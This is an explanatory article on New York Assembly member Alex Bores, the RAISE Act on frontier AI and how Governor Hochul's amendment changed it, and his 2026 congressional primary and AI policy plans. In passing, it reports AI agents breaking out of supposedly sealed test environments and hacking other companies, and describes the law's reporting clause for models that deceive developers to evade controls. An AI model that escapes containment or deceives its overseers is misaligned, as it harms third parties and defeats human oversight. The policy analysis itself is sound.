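# Alex Bores, the RAISE Act and the 2026 campaign for New York's 12th district

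## Who is Alex Bores, and how did an engineer come to write AI law?

Alex Bores is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and a former engineer at the data-analysis company Palantir. He and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most powerful AI models. He became known well beyond the state during his 2025–26 run for Congress in Manhattan, when Leading the Future, a political committee with money from AI investors and executives, made him its first target. He lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member.

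Gioino (2026) wrote in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* that the committee had spent more than $7.6 million against Bores because of the RAISE Act. That is an unusually large sum to spend against a second-term state legislator, and little in his career before 2025 suggested he would face such spending.

### From labor relations to software

Bores earned his first degree, in industrial relations and economics, from Cornell University in 2013. The Cornell Daily Sun's *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores ’13, Architect of AI Regulation Bill*, a profile from early in his congressional campaign, traces his choice of subject to a 1998 lockout of broadcast workers, when he stood on a picket line as a child. At Cornell he won a student seat on the board of trustees and helped run a campaign against Nike, which had refused severance pay to 1,800 workers in Honduras. Cornell and other universities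 cancelled their contracts with the company, and in 2010 it paid the workers $1.5 million.

Bores worked for City Council member Jessica Lappin in 2008 and 2009, handling constituents' problems. After Cornell he spent about a year at Cornerstone Research, an economic consulting firm, and in November 2014 he joined Palantir as a data scientist. He later earned the degree he would campaign on, a master's in computer science from Georgia Tech with a specialization in machine learning. Ballotpedia's *Alex Bores*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of American elections, dates the degree to 2020.

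### Palantir and the disputed departure

Palantir sells software that lets an organization combine and search data from separate systems, and government agencies are among its main customers. Bores moved up from data scientist to project lead. By the time he left, he was one of a few people leading the company's federal government work, according to *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) in City & State, a New York politics magazine.

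Bores likes to mention his investigative projects. He told The Cornell Daily Sun that he worked on Medicare fraud, the opioid epidemic and cases against big banks over the Great Recession. The opioid work was for the Justice Department, which was looking for pharmacies that overprescribed. He also worked on projects with the Centers for Disease Control and the Department of Veterans Affairs. His official biography, the New York State Assembly's *Assemblymember Alex Bores*, also lists violent-crime cases in New York City, on which he assisted the Justice Department and two Manhattan district attorneys.

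Bores says he never did work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Palantir customer that has mattered most to his political career. ICE was using Palantir's software before he joined the company. One arm of ICE, Homeland Security Investigations, pursues trafficking and terrorism cases, and another, Enforcement and Removal Operations, deports people. Early in Donald Trump's first term, Palantir maintained that it worked only with the investigators, but in 2017 The Intercept reported that the deportation arm also had access to Palantir's case-management system. Well before Bores left, people inside and outside Palantir were calling on it to drop the ICE contract.

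Bores says that he objected internally and that the contract was a major reason he left. In 2022 he said he had quit "when they made the decision to renew" without safeguards he had recommended. But he left in March 2019, with his next job already lined up, and ICE renewed the contract five months later, in August. His campaign spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, told City & State that he had expected the renewal and made plans to leave once it was clear that Palantir would let ICE's deportation arm use its software. She said he gave up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a non-disclosure agreement. She also said he had turned down a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract. Bores himself gave little detail about his internal objections beyond conversations with colleagues. This account is consistent with his leaving because he expected the renewal, but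 it matches his 2022 wording only if Palantir had decided to renew months before the contract was renewed.

Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) noted that the story became a key part of his message in the congressional race. Bloomberg also reported conflicting accounts of the circumstances of his departure, which Bores disputes.

Some critics did not think his reasons for leaving mattered. Kirsten John Foy, who heads the civil rights nonprofit Arc of Justice, argued in January 2026 that New York could not reject ICE while sending people to Washington who had built careers in the machinery behind it. Cass answered that Bores supports abolishing the agency. Current and former Palantir employees have donated to all of Bores's campaigns, though on the first day of his congressional race, current employees gave $15,200, just over 1% of the $1.2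 million he raised.

### Into the Assembly

After Palantir, Bores joined Merlon, a now-closed AI company that sold anti-money-laundering software to banks. He ran its commercial division and was for a time acting general manager. From 2020 to 2022 he worked at Promise, which builds payment systems for utilities and public agencies. His work on Covid relief dates from this period. According to his biography, he built software that local governments used to keep heat and water running for 50,000 families. In *Alex Bores* (2026), an essay for The Nation, Bores writes that he spent nearly a decade in the technology industry before running for office, though the dates add up to a little over seven years.

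He had meanwhile served as a Democratic district leader on the East Side, an unpaid party post. In March 2022 he entered the race for the open Assembly seat in the 73rd district, which runs from the Upper East Side down through Midtown East to Murray Hill. The Democratic primary effectively decided the race. Ballotpedia gives Bores 3,207 of 11,208 votes, or 28.6%, 439 more than the runner-up, Adam Roberts. In November he beat his Republican opponent with 73.7% of the vote. He took his seat on January 1, 2023, and won again in 2024 by a similar margin, after facing no primary opponent.

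Bores says he was the first Democrat with a computer science degree to win an election for any office in New York. He told The Cornell Daily Sun that he finds this "10 percent cool and 90 percent horrifying". Little in his first term reflects that training. The bills listed in his biography are mostly small and practical, and none concerns AI. They include a higher maximum fine for telemarketers, registration of mopeds at the point of sale, and a rule that employees keep the rights to their own inventions. One bill encouraged state agencies to consider cloud computing. Another, which passed only the Assembly, would have had the state study "smart guns" that are coded to one user.

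The RAISE Act came in Bores's second term. By his account, it built on safety commitments that the largest AI developers had already made publicly. The bill was meant to give those commitments the force of law, so that competition could not push companies to do less than they had promised. A legislator with his background could at least judge what the commitments were worth. Gioino reports that passing the bill took a coalition of 55 organizations, with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools. Bores said the opposition always came from the same small part of Silicon Valley.

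### How a New York bill becomes law

New York's legislature has two chambers, an Assembly of 150 members and a Senate of 63. A bill normally has a sponsor in each, and Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly while Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. After committees consider a bill, both chambers must pass the same text, each by a majority of all its members.

The bill then goes to the governor. Legislators pass a large share of the year's bills in a rush before the session ends, usually in June, and the governor's office receives them in batches over the following months. Once a bill arrives, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it if the legislature is in session, and thirty days if it is not. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it very rarely does.

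Outside the budget, the governor cannot edit a bill and can only sign or veto it as a whole. In practice, she can still get changes through a chapter amendment, named after the numbered "chapter" that each newly signed bill becomes in the state's laws for that year. Her office tells the sponsors what changes she wants before she will sign, and the two sides negotiate a second bill that amends the first. She then signs the original on the understanding that the legislature will pass the agreed changes, usually early in the next session. The sponsors bargain from a weak position because a veto would most likely leave them with no law, and the governor's office can use the approaching year-end deadline to put pressure on them.

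Both chambers of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition of substantial changes. People who praise or attack "the RAISE Act" may therefore mean either the version the legislature passed or the one Hochul agreed to.

### An open seat in Manhattan

At the start of September 2025, while the bill was waiting for Hochul's decision, Jerry Nadler announced that he would not run for re-election to Congress. Nadler had represented Manhattan in the House for more than three decades and had chaired the Judiciary Committee during both of Trump's impeachments. His district, New York's 12th (NY-12), includes Midtown, the Upper East Side, the Upper West Side and all of Bores's Assembly district. Bores declared his candidacy in October.

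The Democratic nominee in NY-12 can expect to win the seat, so the June primary was the contest that mattered. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) calls the district overwhelmingly Democratic. The Cornell Daily Sun dates the district's last Republican victory to 1958, but that date is less reliable than it sounds because redistricting has since moved the number 12 around the city, for a time to a district in Brooklyn.

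By the end of 2025 the race had ten candidates. Lasher had worked for both Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and both had endorsed him. Jack Schlossberg is a grandson of President Kennedy. George Conway, a former Republican lawyer, was known for criticizing Trump, and Nina Schwalbe is a public health researcher. Only registered party members can vote in a New York primary, and in a congressional primary the candidate with the most votes wins, without a runoff. With so many candidates, a modest share of the vote can be enough to win, as Bores knew from 2022.

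Those conditions also make a primary attractive to outside spenders, since their advertising has to persuade relatively few people. In the 2025–26 elections, American law let one person give a candidate's campaign at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A super PAC, by contrast, is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend without limit for or against candidates, but it may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one.

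An advertisement that a super PAC buys on those terms is an independent expenditure, which the committee must report to the Federal Election Commission. In the last weeks before a vote, it must report all but small sums within 24 hours, so outsiders can follow the amounts almost as the money is spent. The source of the money can be harder to trace, because super PACs must name their donors, but a donor may be a nonprofit that does not have to name its own. Leading the Future, a super PAC network, opposed Bores through an affiliate called Think Big. Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC aligned with a nonprofit that had received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, spent money to support him.

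Bores gave up his Assembly seat to run for Congress. City & State's *Vanessa Aronson is running for Assembly* (2025) reported that Aronson, who had come second in a City Council primary in June 2025, filed for the seat that September on the condition that he ran for Congress. She was the only candidate on the ballot for the seat in November 2026. Bores's term ends on January 1, 2027, and he holds no other public office. Future Caucus' *Assemblymember Alex Bores* lists him as co-chair of the New York Future Caucus, a group of younger legislators, but that is not a government post. His next job is at Who Decides, the AI policy nonprofit he launched in September 2026 with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers.

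## What does the RAISE Act require, and what was lost before it was signed?

The chapter amendment that Hochul demanded replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The version that takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It drops the original's strictest rule, a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass harm.

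### From bill to law

Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly on March 5, 2025, and Gounardes, a Democrat from Brooklyn, sponsored it in the Senate. Lasher was one of the Assembly co-sponsors. After two rounds of amendments, both chambers passed it on June 12. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that the bill did not reach Hochul until December, which gave its opponents almost six months to lobby her.

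On the day of the signing, Gounardes and Bores said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill, but they didn't break down the sum (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). Some of the industry groups that pressed for changes had also held fundraisers for Hochul, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

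Hochul's opening offer nearly copied SB 53, California's law on frontier models, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). California had changed SB 53 significantly at the urging of AI developers before enacting it. The offer would have cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $1 million and given companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident. Hochul treated it as her best offer, the sponsors could not accept it, and the talks seemed stuck for a time.

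The sponsors then won several things back. The 72-hour deadline returned, along with a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A new state office would oversee the law. Two wording changes also mattered. Developers would have to describe how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them as in California's law, and they would have to do so "in detail".

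Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025. In her approval memo, she complained that it imposed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity". She had a point about the deployment ban, since the bill never defined "unreasonable risk", but American courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness in negligence cases.

Bores introduced the agreed chapter amendment, A9449, on January 6, 2026, but its Senate companion, S8828, became law. The Assembly passed S8828 on March 11 and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the legislative history in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was March 19 by a simple count, so the stricter version seems to have been formally in force for eight days. The state code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise)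 Act* (2026), now lists only the amended article, effective January 1, 2027.

### The two texts

Both versions start with models that took more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train, and both apply only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. They differ in how they determine which companies have the heaviest duties.

The bill as passed, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used computing cost to decide which models and developers it covered. A model had to cost more than $100 million to train at average US cloud prices, and its developer had to have spent more than $100 million training such models. The amending bill, from the New York State Assembly (2026), uses revenue instead. A company above the computing threshold is a "frontier developer" with a few duties. It becomes a "large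 frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations, later fine-tuning included |
| Models distilled from larger ones | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | Covered only if their own training passes 10^26 operations |
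| Companies with full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Scale of harm | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property loss, in a single incident |
| Deploying a dangerous model | Banned if it creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban |
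| Safety document | A published protocol that would "appropriately reduce" the risk if it worked | A published framework, in detail, which the developer must follow |
| Use inside the company | Mostly counts as deployment, so the ban applies | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, every three months by default |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
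| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, plus the attorney general |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Losing the deployment ban matters most. Under the bill as passed, the attorney general could have asked a court to block a release by showing that the risk was unreasonable. The amended law leaves that judgment to the developer, which must explain in its frontier AI framework how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and weighs all this when deciding whether to deploy. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its framework or making misleading statements about it. But a risky release that complied with the framework would not itself violate the act.

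The original bill also required a developer's protocol to contain reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk, and it required the developer to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended law requires developers to write a framework covering ten listed topics and to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. It sets no general standard for how good the safeguards must be.

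Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, giving it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The passed bill's $5 million threshold was aimed at distilled versions of frontier models. Most of them would probably fall outside the amended law, because its threshold is based only on computing operations.

The final text is stricter in other places. The casualty threshold is half the original figure, and catastrophic risk now includes harm from a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The original definition covered only weapons of mass destruction and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5% or more. They must also pay for the new office, which can write rules and consider further reporting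 requirements.

Summaries from around the time of the signing can mislead. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a comparison by the law firm DWT, combines the passed bill's threshold of 100 deaths with the amendment's new office, although neither text contains both.

### What happens if someone steals a model?

Suppose hackers break into an AI company with $5 billion in revenue and copy a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They can now run the model themselves and try to remove its safeguards, but no one has been harmed yet.

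Under the bill the legislature passed, a theft of model weights counted as a "safety incident" if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If the thieves were a group trying to build a biological weapon, the company would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the homeland security division. If an employee had copied the weights without permission and deleted the copy the same day, the company could have argued that the risk had not increased.

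The amended law lists theft of weights as a critical safety incident only when it "results in death or bodily injury", so the company in the example would not have to report the theft, even if it knew that the thieves were looking for a weapon. One other clause, which does not require an injury, makes developers report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It could apply here only if the model had helped with its own theft. The company's framework must still describe how it protects unreleased weights, so the attorney general could sue if the hackers got in because the company had ignored its own security practices. But the state might not learn of the theft until long afterwards, if at all.

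I think this is the amendment's most consequential change after the loss of the deployment ban, since the point of early warning is to learn of a theft before anyone uses the model to hurt people.

Now suppose the victim is a start-up that has raised billions from investors and spent $300 million training its model, but has only $40 million in revenue. Under the passed bill, it had the same duties as the largest companies. Under the amended law, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it deploys a model, it must publish a short report with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents on the same deadlines as large developers. It does not have to have a framework, file summaries of internal risk or register. The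 clause on fines of $1 million and $3 million covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for breaching the start-up's remaining duties.

Incidents similar to those in these gaps have already happened. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions several cases in which developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. The bill the legislature passed covered a model acting on its own without a user's request if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, a breakout that injured no one and caused no catastrophic loss would be covered only if it met the conditions on deception.

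### The case against the act

The most common objection to state AI laws is that a company usually offers the same model in every state, so it could face many different sets of rules. A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation and that the most restrictive states should not set national policy.

This was a fair complaint about the passed bill, which differed from California's law in its definitions, thresholds and ban, but it is much weaker against the amended law. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require identical, which is right apart from small differences in wording, such as "in detail". The two laws also define catastrophic risk the same way. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology industry group, welcomed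 the signing because the alignment reduced the patchwork of state laws. New York's office may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

The remaining differences mostly make New York's law stricter than California's. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, caps fines at $1 million and does not give its oversight agency broad power to write rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and the firm's earlier comparison. A company can satisfy both states by using New York's deadlines. California's law took effect in January 2026, and a third state's law, Illinois's SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The reply to the patchwork objection holds only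 as long as any further state laws stay close to the same model.

The second objection is about competitiveness. President Trump has warned that excessive regulation would help China. The legislature answers in the amended law's opening findings that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, which suggests that the added cost is modest. The act also exempts academic research at New York's colleges and universities. The switch from a test based on computing cost to one based on revenue may favor the foreign competitors that worry the critics. City & State pointed out that the original test would have covered Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenue.

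There are also constitutional arguments against the Act. In a 2025 article republished by Mondaq, DWT expected the federal government to argue that the required disclosures are compelled speech, in breach of the First Amendment. DWT also expected it to argue that the Act violates the "dormant commerce clause", the doctrine that states may not unduly burden trade across state lines, because New York's standards would in effect dictate how a developer manages its model everywhere.

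The state can answer a speech challenge by arguing that each company writes its own framework and describes its own practices. Courts generally give states more room to require factual disclosures from businesses than to require opinions, but it is debatable whether an assessment of catastrophic risk is fact or opinion. The state can answer a commerce challenge by pointing to the law's limited scope and how little it adds to California's. If a court struck down one clause, the rest would stand under the amendment.

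Federal preemption is the most serious threat to the law. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026), in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, noted that Hochul signed the act eight days after Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and creates an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. An executive order cannot by itself ban states from enforcing their AI laws, although StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes this one as doing so. Congress would have to displace the laws or authorize an agency to do so, or a court would have to strike them down.

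In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably suspend much of the RAISE Act, though the federal duties might replace part of what New York lost. The bill was still a discussion draft in November. Attorney General Letitia James had earlier joined a bipartisan coalition against federal limits on state AI safeguards, and Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

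### Did Hochul gut it?

Some supporters of regulation have the opposite complaint, that Hochul kept the act's name but removed its substance. They can point to the missing ban, the gap on stolen weights and fines a tenth of their original size. Only companies with at least $500 million in revenue can face these fines, so a first fine of $1 million would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a negligible share for the largest developers.

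The sponsors treated the signing as a victory. Gounardes told City & State that the industry had tried to write its own safety laws, but New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". Bores made the narrower claim that the negotiations had moved the bill beyond SB 53 and proved that California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

Bores's claim is better supported. New York did go further than California on deadlines, oversight and repeat fines, and the amended law has some force because the state can now sue a company that breaks its own published commitments. But the critics are right about the kind of law it is. The legislature passed disclosure rules and a limit on what developers may deploy, and Hochul signed on condition that the limit be removed, leaving only the disclosure rules and the duty of companies to keep their own commitments. How much these achieve will depend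 heavily on the officials who read the disclosures.

### Enforcement

On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the new office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became its deputy director. Bores, Gounardes and James joined Hochul at the announcement. She said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems, which the act does not require.

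DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. Large frontier developers must register by January 1 or risk a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of any others. On November 17, James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit in her office, led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in its Economic Justice Division. The unit will bring cases under the RAISE Act and help enforce other state laws, including rules on how chatbots respond to signs of suicidal thinking. It was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

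The public will see little of what companies submit. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law, and DIGIT's first annual report, with anonymized totals, is not due until January 2028. Other governments may see more, since the office can share reports with them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed using an existing platform for financial regulators to share them securely between states.

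As of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have sued to block the act, although Trump set up a task force to bring such cases almost a year ago.

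## What does Bores say about AI risk, and what would he have government do?

Bores thinks the chance that AI will cause human extinction is high enough that the federal government should act on it. He also says he uses AI "all the time" and is excited about what it could do for medicine. He said this to a panel of journalists about seven weeks before the primary, in the New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026).

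### The dangers and benefits he sees

One of the journalists, Ben Smith, asked for his "p-doom", an informal term for a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. Bores would not give a number but agreed that it was at least one percentage point. He said that the median AI researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10%, which seemed reasonable to him. That figure is at the high end of what surveys have found. A 2023 survey of almost 2,800 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts found a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. His argument would also hold at 5%, since he thinks any risk of extinction "measurable in percentage points" is a matter for the federal government.

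Smith also asked about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Bores mildly rejected that prediction, saying he had "some disagreements on the exact calculations".

He says less about how a catastrophe would happen. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), he said AI research could lead to "very significant harms" if people misused it or did it unsafely. The RAISE Act's definitions are more specific and cover weapons of mass destruction and crimes committed by AI. In the May interview he raised loss of control only in passing, when he said five billionaires would continue to control AI "insofar as they still have control".

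In *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bores described himself as bullish about AI in the short term and wary in the long term. By "long term" he meant harms that have not arrived or are only starting, which need not be decades away. He worked at a start-up that used early transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, and he told Tech Brew that he had not expected AI to progress so quickly.

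He sounds surer about jobs. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, an essay for The Nation, Bores (2026) wrote that "tens of millions of workers face displacement" and that the disruption had already reached New York's offices and hospitals. He was more careful in *AI Is Moving Fast*, an op-ed on his plan for an AI dividend, where he wrote that AI executives want to replace human labor entirely but may not succeed, and that mass unemployment is a risk to prepare for. The op-ed's claim is easier to defend. In both pieces he worries about who will get the gains. He compares AI with industrialization and electrification, when in his view the main question was whether workers would have a voice or wealthy industrialists would decide for them.

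Bores talks most personally about AI's possible medical benefits. His mother has multiple sclerosis, and he hopes AI will help with autoimmune diseases, which are among the hardest for doctors to treat. He also thinks government and schools could make much better use of existing AI tools.

Bores counts himself among the 80% of Americans who, he says, see both benefits and harms in AI and want a say in it. He says the rest are evenly split between those who want to put the genie back in the bottle and those who want to "let it rip". By September 2026 he was saying that 80% wanted more regulation. Gioino compared this with an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from that February and March, in which 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. So Bores is right that a majority in both parties wants more regulation, but it seems to be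 smaller than he says. It may also not be very motivated, since he said on the podcast that AI probably wouldn't rank near the top of his constituents' concerns.

### His case for regulation

The RAISE Act holds AI companies to their own safety promises. Bores calls this light-touch regulation and describes the requirement as "design your own safety plan and stick to it".

The act's weakness is that each company decides how much to promise. If a company can be fined for breaking a specific promise but not for making a vague one, its lawyers will recommend the vague one. The bill the legislature passed dealt with this by setting a general standard for safeguards and banning dangerous releases, but Hochul had both provisions removed. When the panel asked whether the act was good enough, Bores said it "doesn't go far enough". He added that it was the strongest AI safety law in the country, which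 embarrassed him on the country's behalf.

He also argues that people who understand the technology should write its rules. His degree meant that he "wasn't intimidated", he told Tech Brew, and his years in the industry showed him what drives companies' behavior. The best evidence for this is how he drafted the RAISE Act. He sent a first version to all the major developers in August 2024, revised it, sent another in December and received more edits after publishing the bill in March. A legislator without his training would have found it harder to tell which of those edits fixed real problems and which only benefited the companies.

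But a legislator who comes from an industry and shows it his drafts may end up writing the law it wants. That is a fair worry about Bores's general rule, though it is hard to believe in his own case because AI investors spent money against him. A legislator with technical training can also rely on weak evidence. Smith pointed out that Bores's doubts about Waymo's driverless cars seemed to come from one ride in Los Angeles, when rain stopped the cars for 10 or 12 minutes. Bores replied that cars stopping in the middle of the street would block traffic in New York, where there is less room to pull over, and that testing should continue. His concern is sensible, but he was still generalizing from one ride about a service that several cities had used for years.

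Bores accepts much of his opponents' case about who should regulate AI. He told Tech Brew that a patchwork of state laws is a real problem and that a federal bill would often be the best solution. But Congress is slow. By his count, it passed 27 laws in 2023, while New York passed 774. He wants states to experiment so that bad policies fade away and the best become national. He has also tried to keep state laws alike. When he wrote New York's law on employees' rights to their inventions, he copied California's exactly, and the tech industry supported it even though it limited what companies could claim.

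This idea of states as laboratories suits catastrophic risk rather badly. A state can see within a year or two whether a new rule for registering mopeds works, but disasters that kill dozens of people are so rare that a useless AI law and an excellent one could look the same for a long time. Incident reports would help, since they include near misses.

OpenAI also likes the laboratory idea, but it thinks the states have now experimented enough. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build a national framework from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The two sponsors of that month's draft House bill also argued for a single framework in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

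Their draft contains several things Bores wants. According to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, it would require independent safety audits, incident reports and disclosure when AI is a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs. In return, it would impose the three-year bar on state laws about model development. The panel asked Bores whether states should be able to pass stronger rules than the federal ones, and he answered "in most cases", depending on the specifics. That leaves room for some preemption, so his support for a federal bill would depend largely on what Congress offers in exchange.

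Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology similarly found that OpenAI's blueprint specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of it depends. Both criticisms support Bores on the order of events, since New York would be giving up an existing law for a testing system that nobody has built yet. His case for separate state rules would be much weaker if Congress already had a good system in place.

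### The February 2026 plan for Congress

Bores's federal plan has eight parts and 43 proposals, which he doesn't want to pass all at once. He told Tech Brew that a single AI bill would be like "one economy bill", and a fight over its most controversial part could keep the rest from passing.

For frontier models, he would extend the RAISE Act nationwide and add independent safety testing, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*. The testing would go well beyond New York's final law, under which developers only have to describe how they use outside evaluators. It would also raise questions that the Institute for Security and Technology put to OpenAI, such as who is qualified to test a model and what counts as failing. The plan, as outlined in *Proposed AI Policy Framework for Congress* (2026), includes more technical experts in government and more money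 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Those measures would help with the question of who is qualified, but someone would still have to decide which results should stop a release.

Companies would have to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. If this covered every theft of a model's weights, it would close the gap in New York's law. Developers would also have to disclose key facts about their models to regulators, and the government would prepare contingency plans for catastrophes. *Bores' eight-point AI plan* (2026) quotes a news report saying he would create ways to hold someone accountable when an AI system causes "demonstrable harm".

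Bores would also have the United States agree on safety standards with its allies to prevent an arms race. Shared standards could stop companies from moving to whichever friendly country has the loosest rules. They would not bind China, the rival that opponents of regulation usually bring up. For China, he would rely on export controls and, in the outline's words, keeping "the door open for international agreements", which expresses a hope for agreements more than a way to reach them.

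Bores would require large companies to report changes in their workforce that result from AI. Those changes are often hard to identify, because a company that overhired can blame AI for its layoffs, and one that fears bad publicity can call the same cuts a reorganization. Even imperfect reports would be useful, though, because Bores's dividend depends on knowing how much work AI has displaced. He would also ban employers from letting AI alone decide whom to hire or fire, and for a transitional period he would require an AI system to have the same license as a person doing the job. He told the panel, for example, that driverless taxis might need a medallion, New York's taxi permit, for a generation, to protect drivers who put their life savings into one.

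The plan also includes age verification, parental consent for AI tools and a national privacy law. Axios noted that Congress has failed to pass such a law for more than a decade. The plan covers deepfakes too, and Bores thinks a solution to them is closer than most people believe. In the state legislature he has promoted C2PA, an industry standard that attaches a record of origin to an image or sound file.

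### Data centers and synthetic DNA

Bores sees data centers as a way to pay for a better electric grid. He told the panel that New York has been trying to upgrade its grid for decades, and that taxpayers or utility customers usually pay. AI companies have almost unlimited capital and will pay for speed, so he would offer them a federal deal. A company that ran on mostly renewable energy, paid for its own grid connection and upgrades, and added a premium for the wider grid would get permits and power ahead of competitors that refused. Bores called this "a narrow path". The deal would work only if the company's payments covered the full cost of serving it, including the generating capacity that a grid keeps in reserve.

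In 2026 he also co-sponsored a state bill for a one-year moratorium on new data centers, which is hard to reconcile with the federal deal. Bores told the panel that companies could play states off against each other, and a pause in New York alone could send construction to New Jersey or Pennsylvania. The moratorium would fit his plan better if the state used the year to write the terms on which building could resume.

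Another state bill that he co-sponsored in 2026 would require screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which companies make to a sequence the customer specifies. Screening checks whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Because this happens before a digital design is made into physical DNA, it guards against biological weapons regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. A state law would do less than a national one if customers could order from companies outside its reach.

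### The AI dividend

In April 2026 Bores proposed an "AI dividend", which would pay Americans directly if AI seriously damaged employment. In Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, he compared it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

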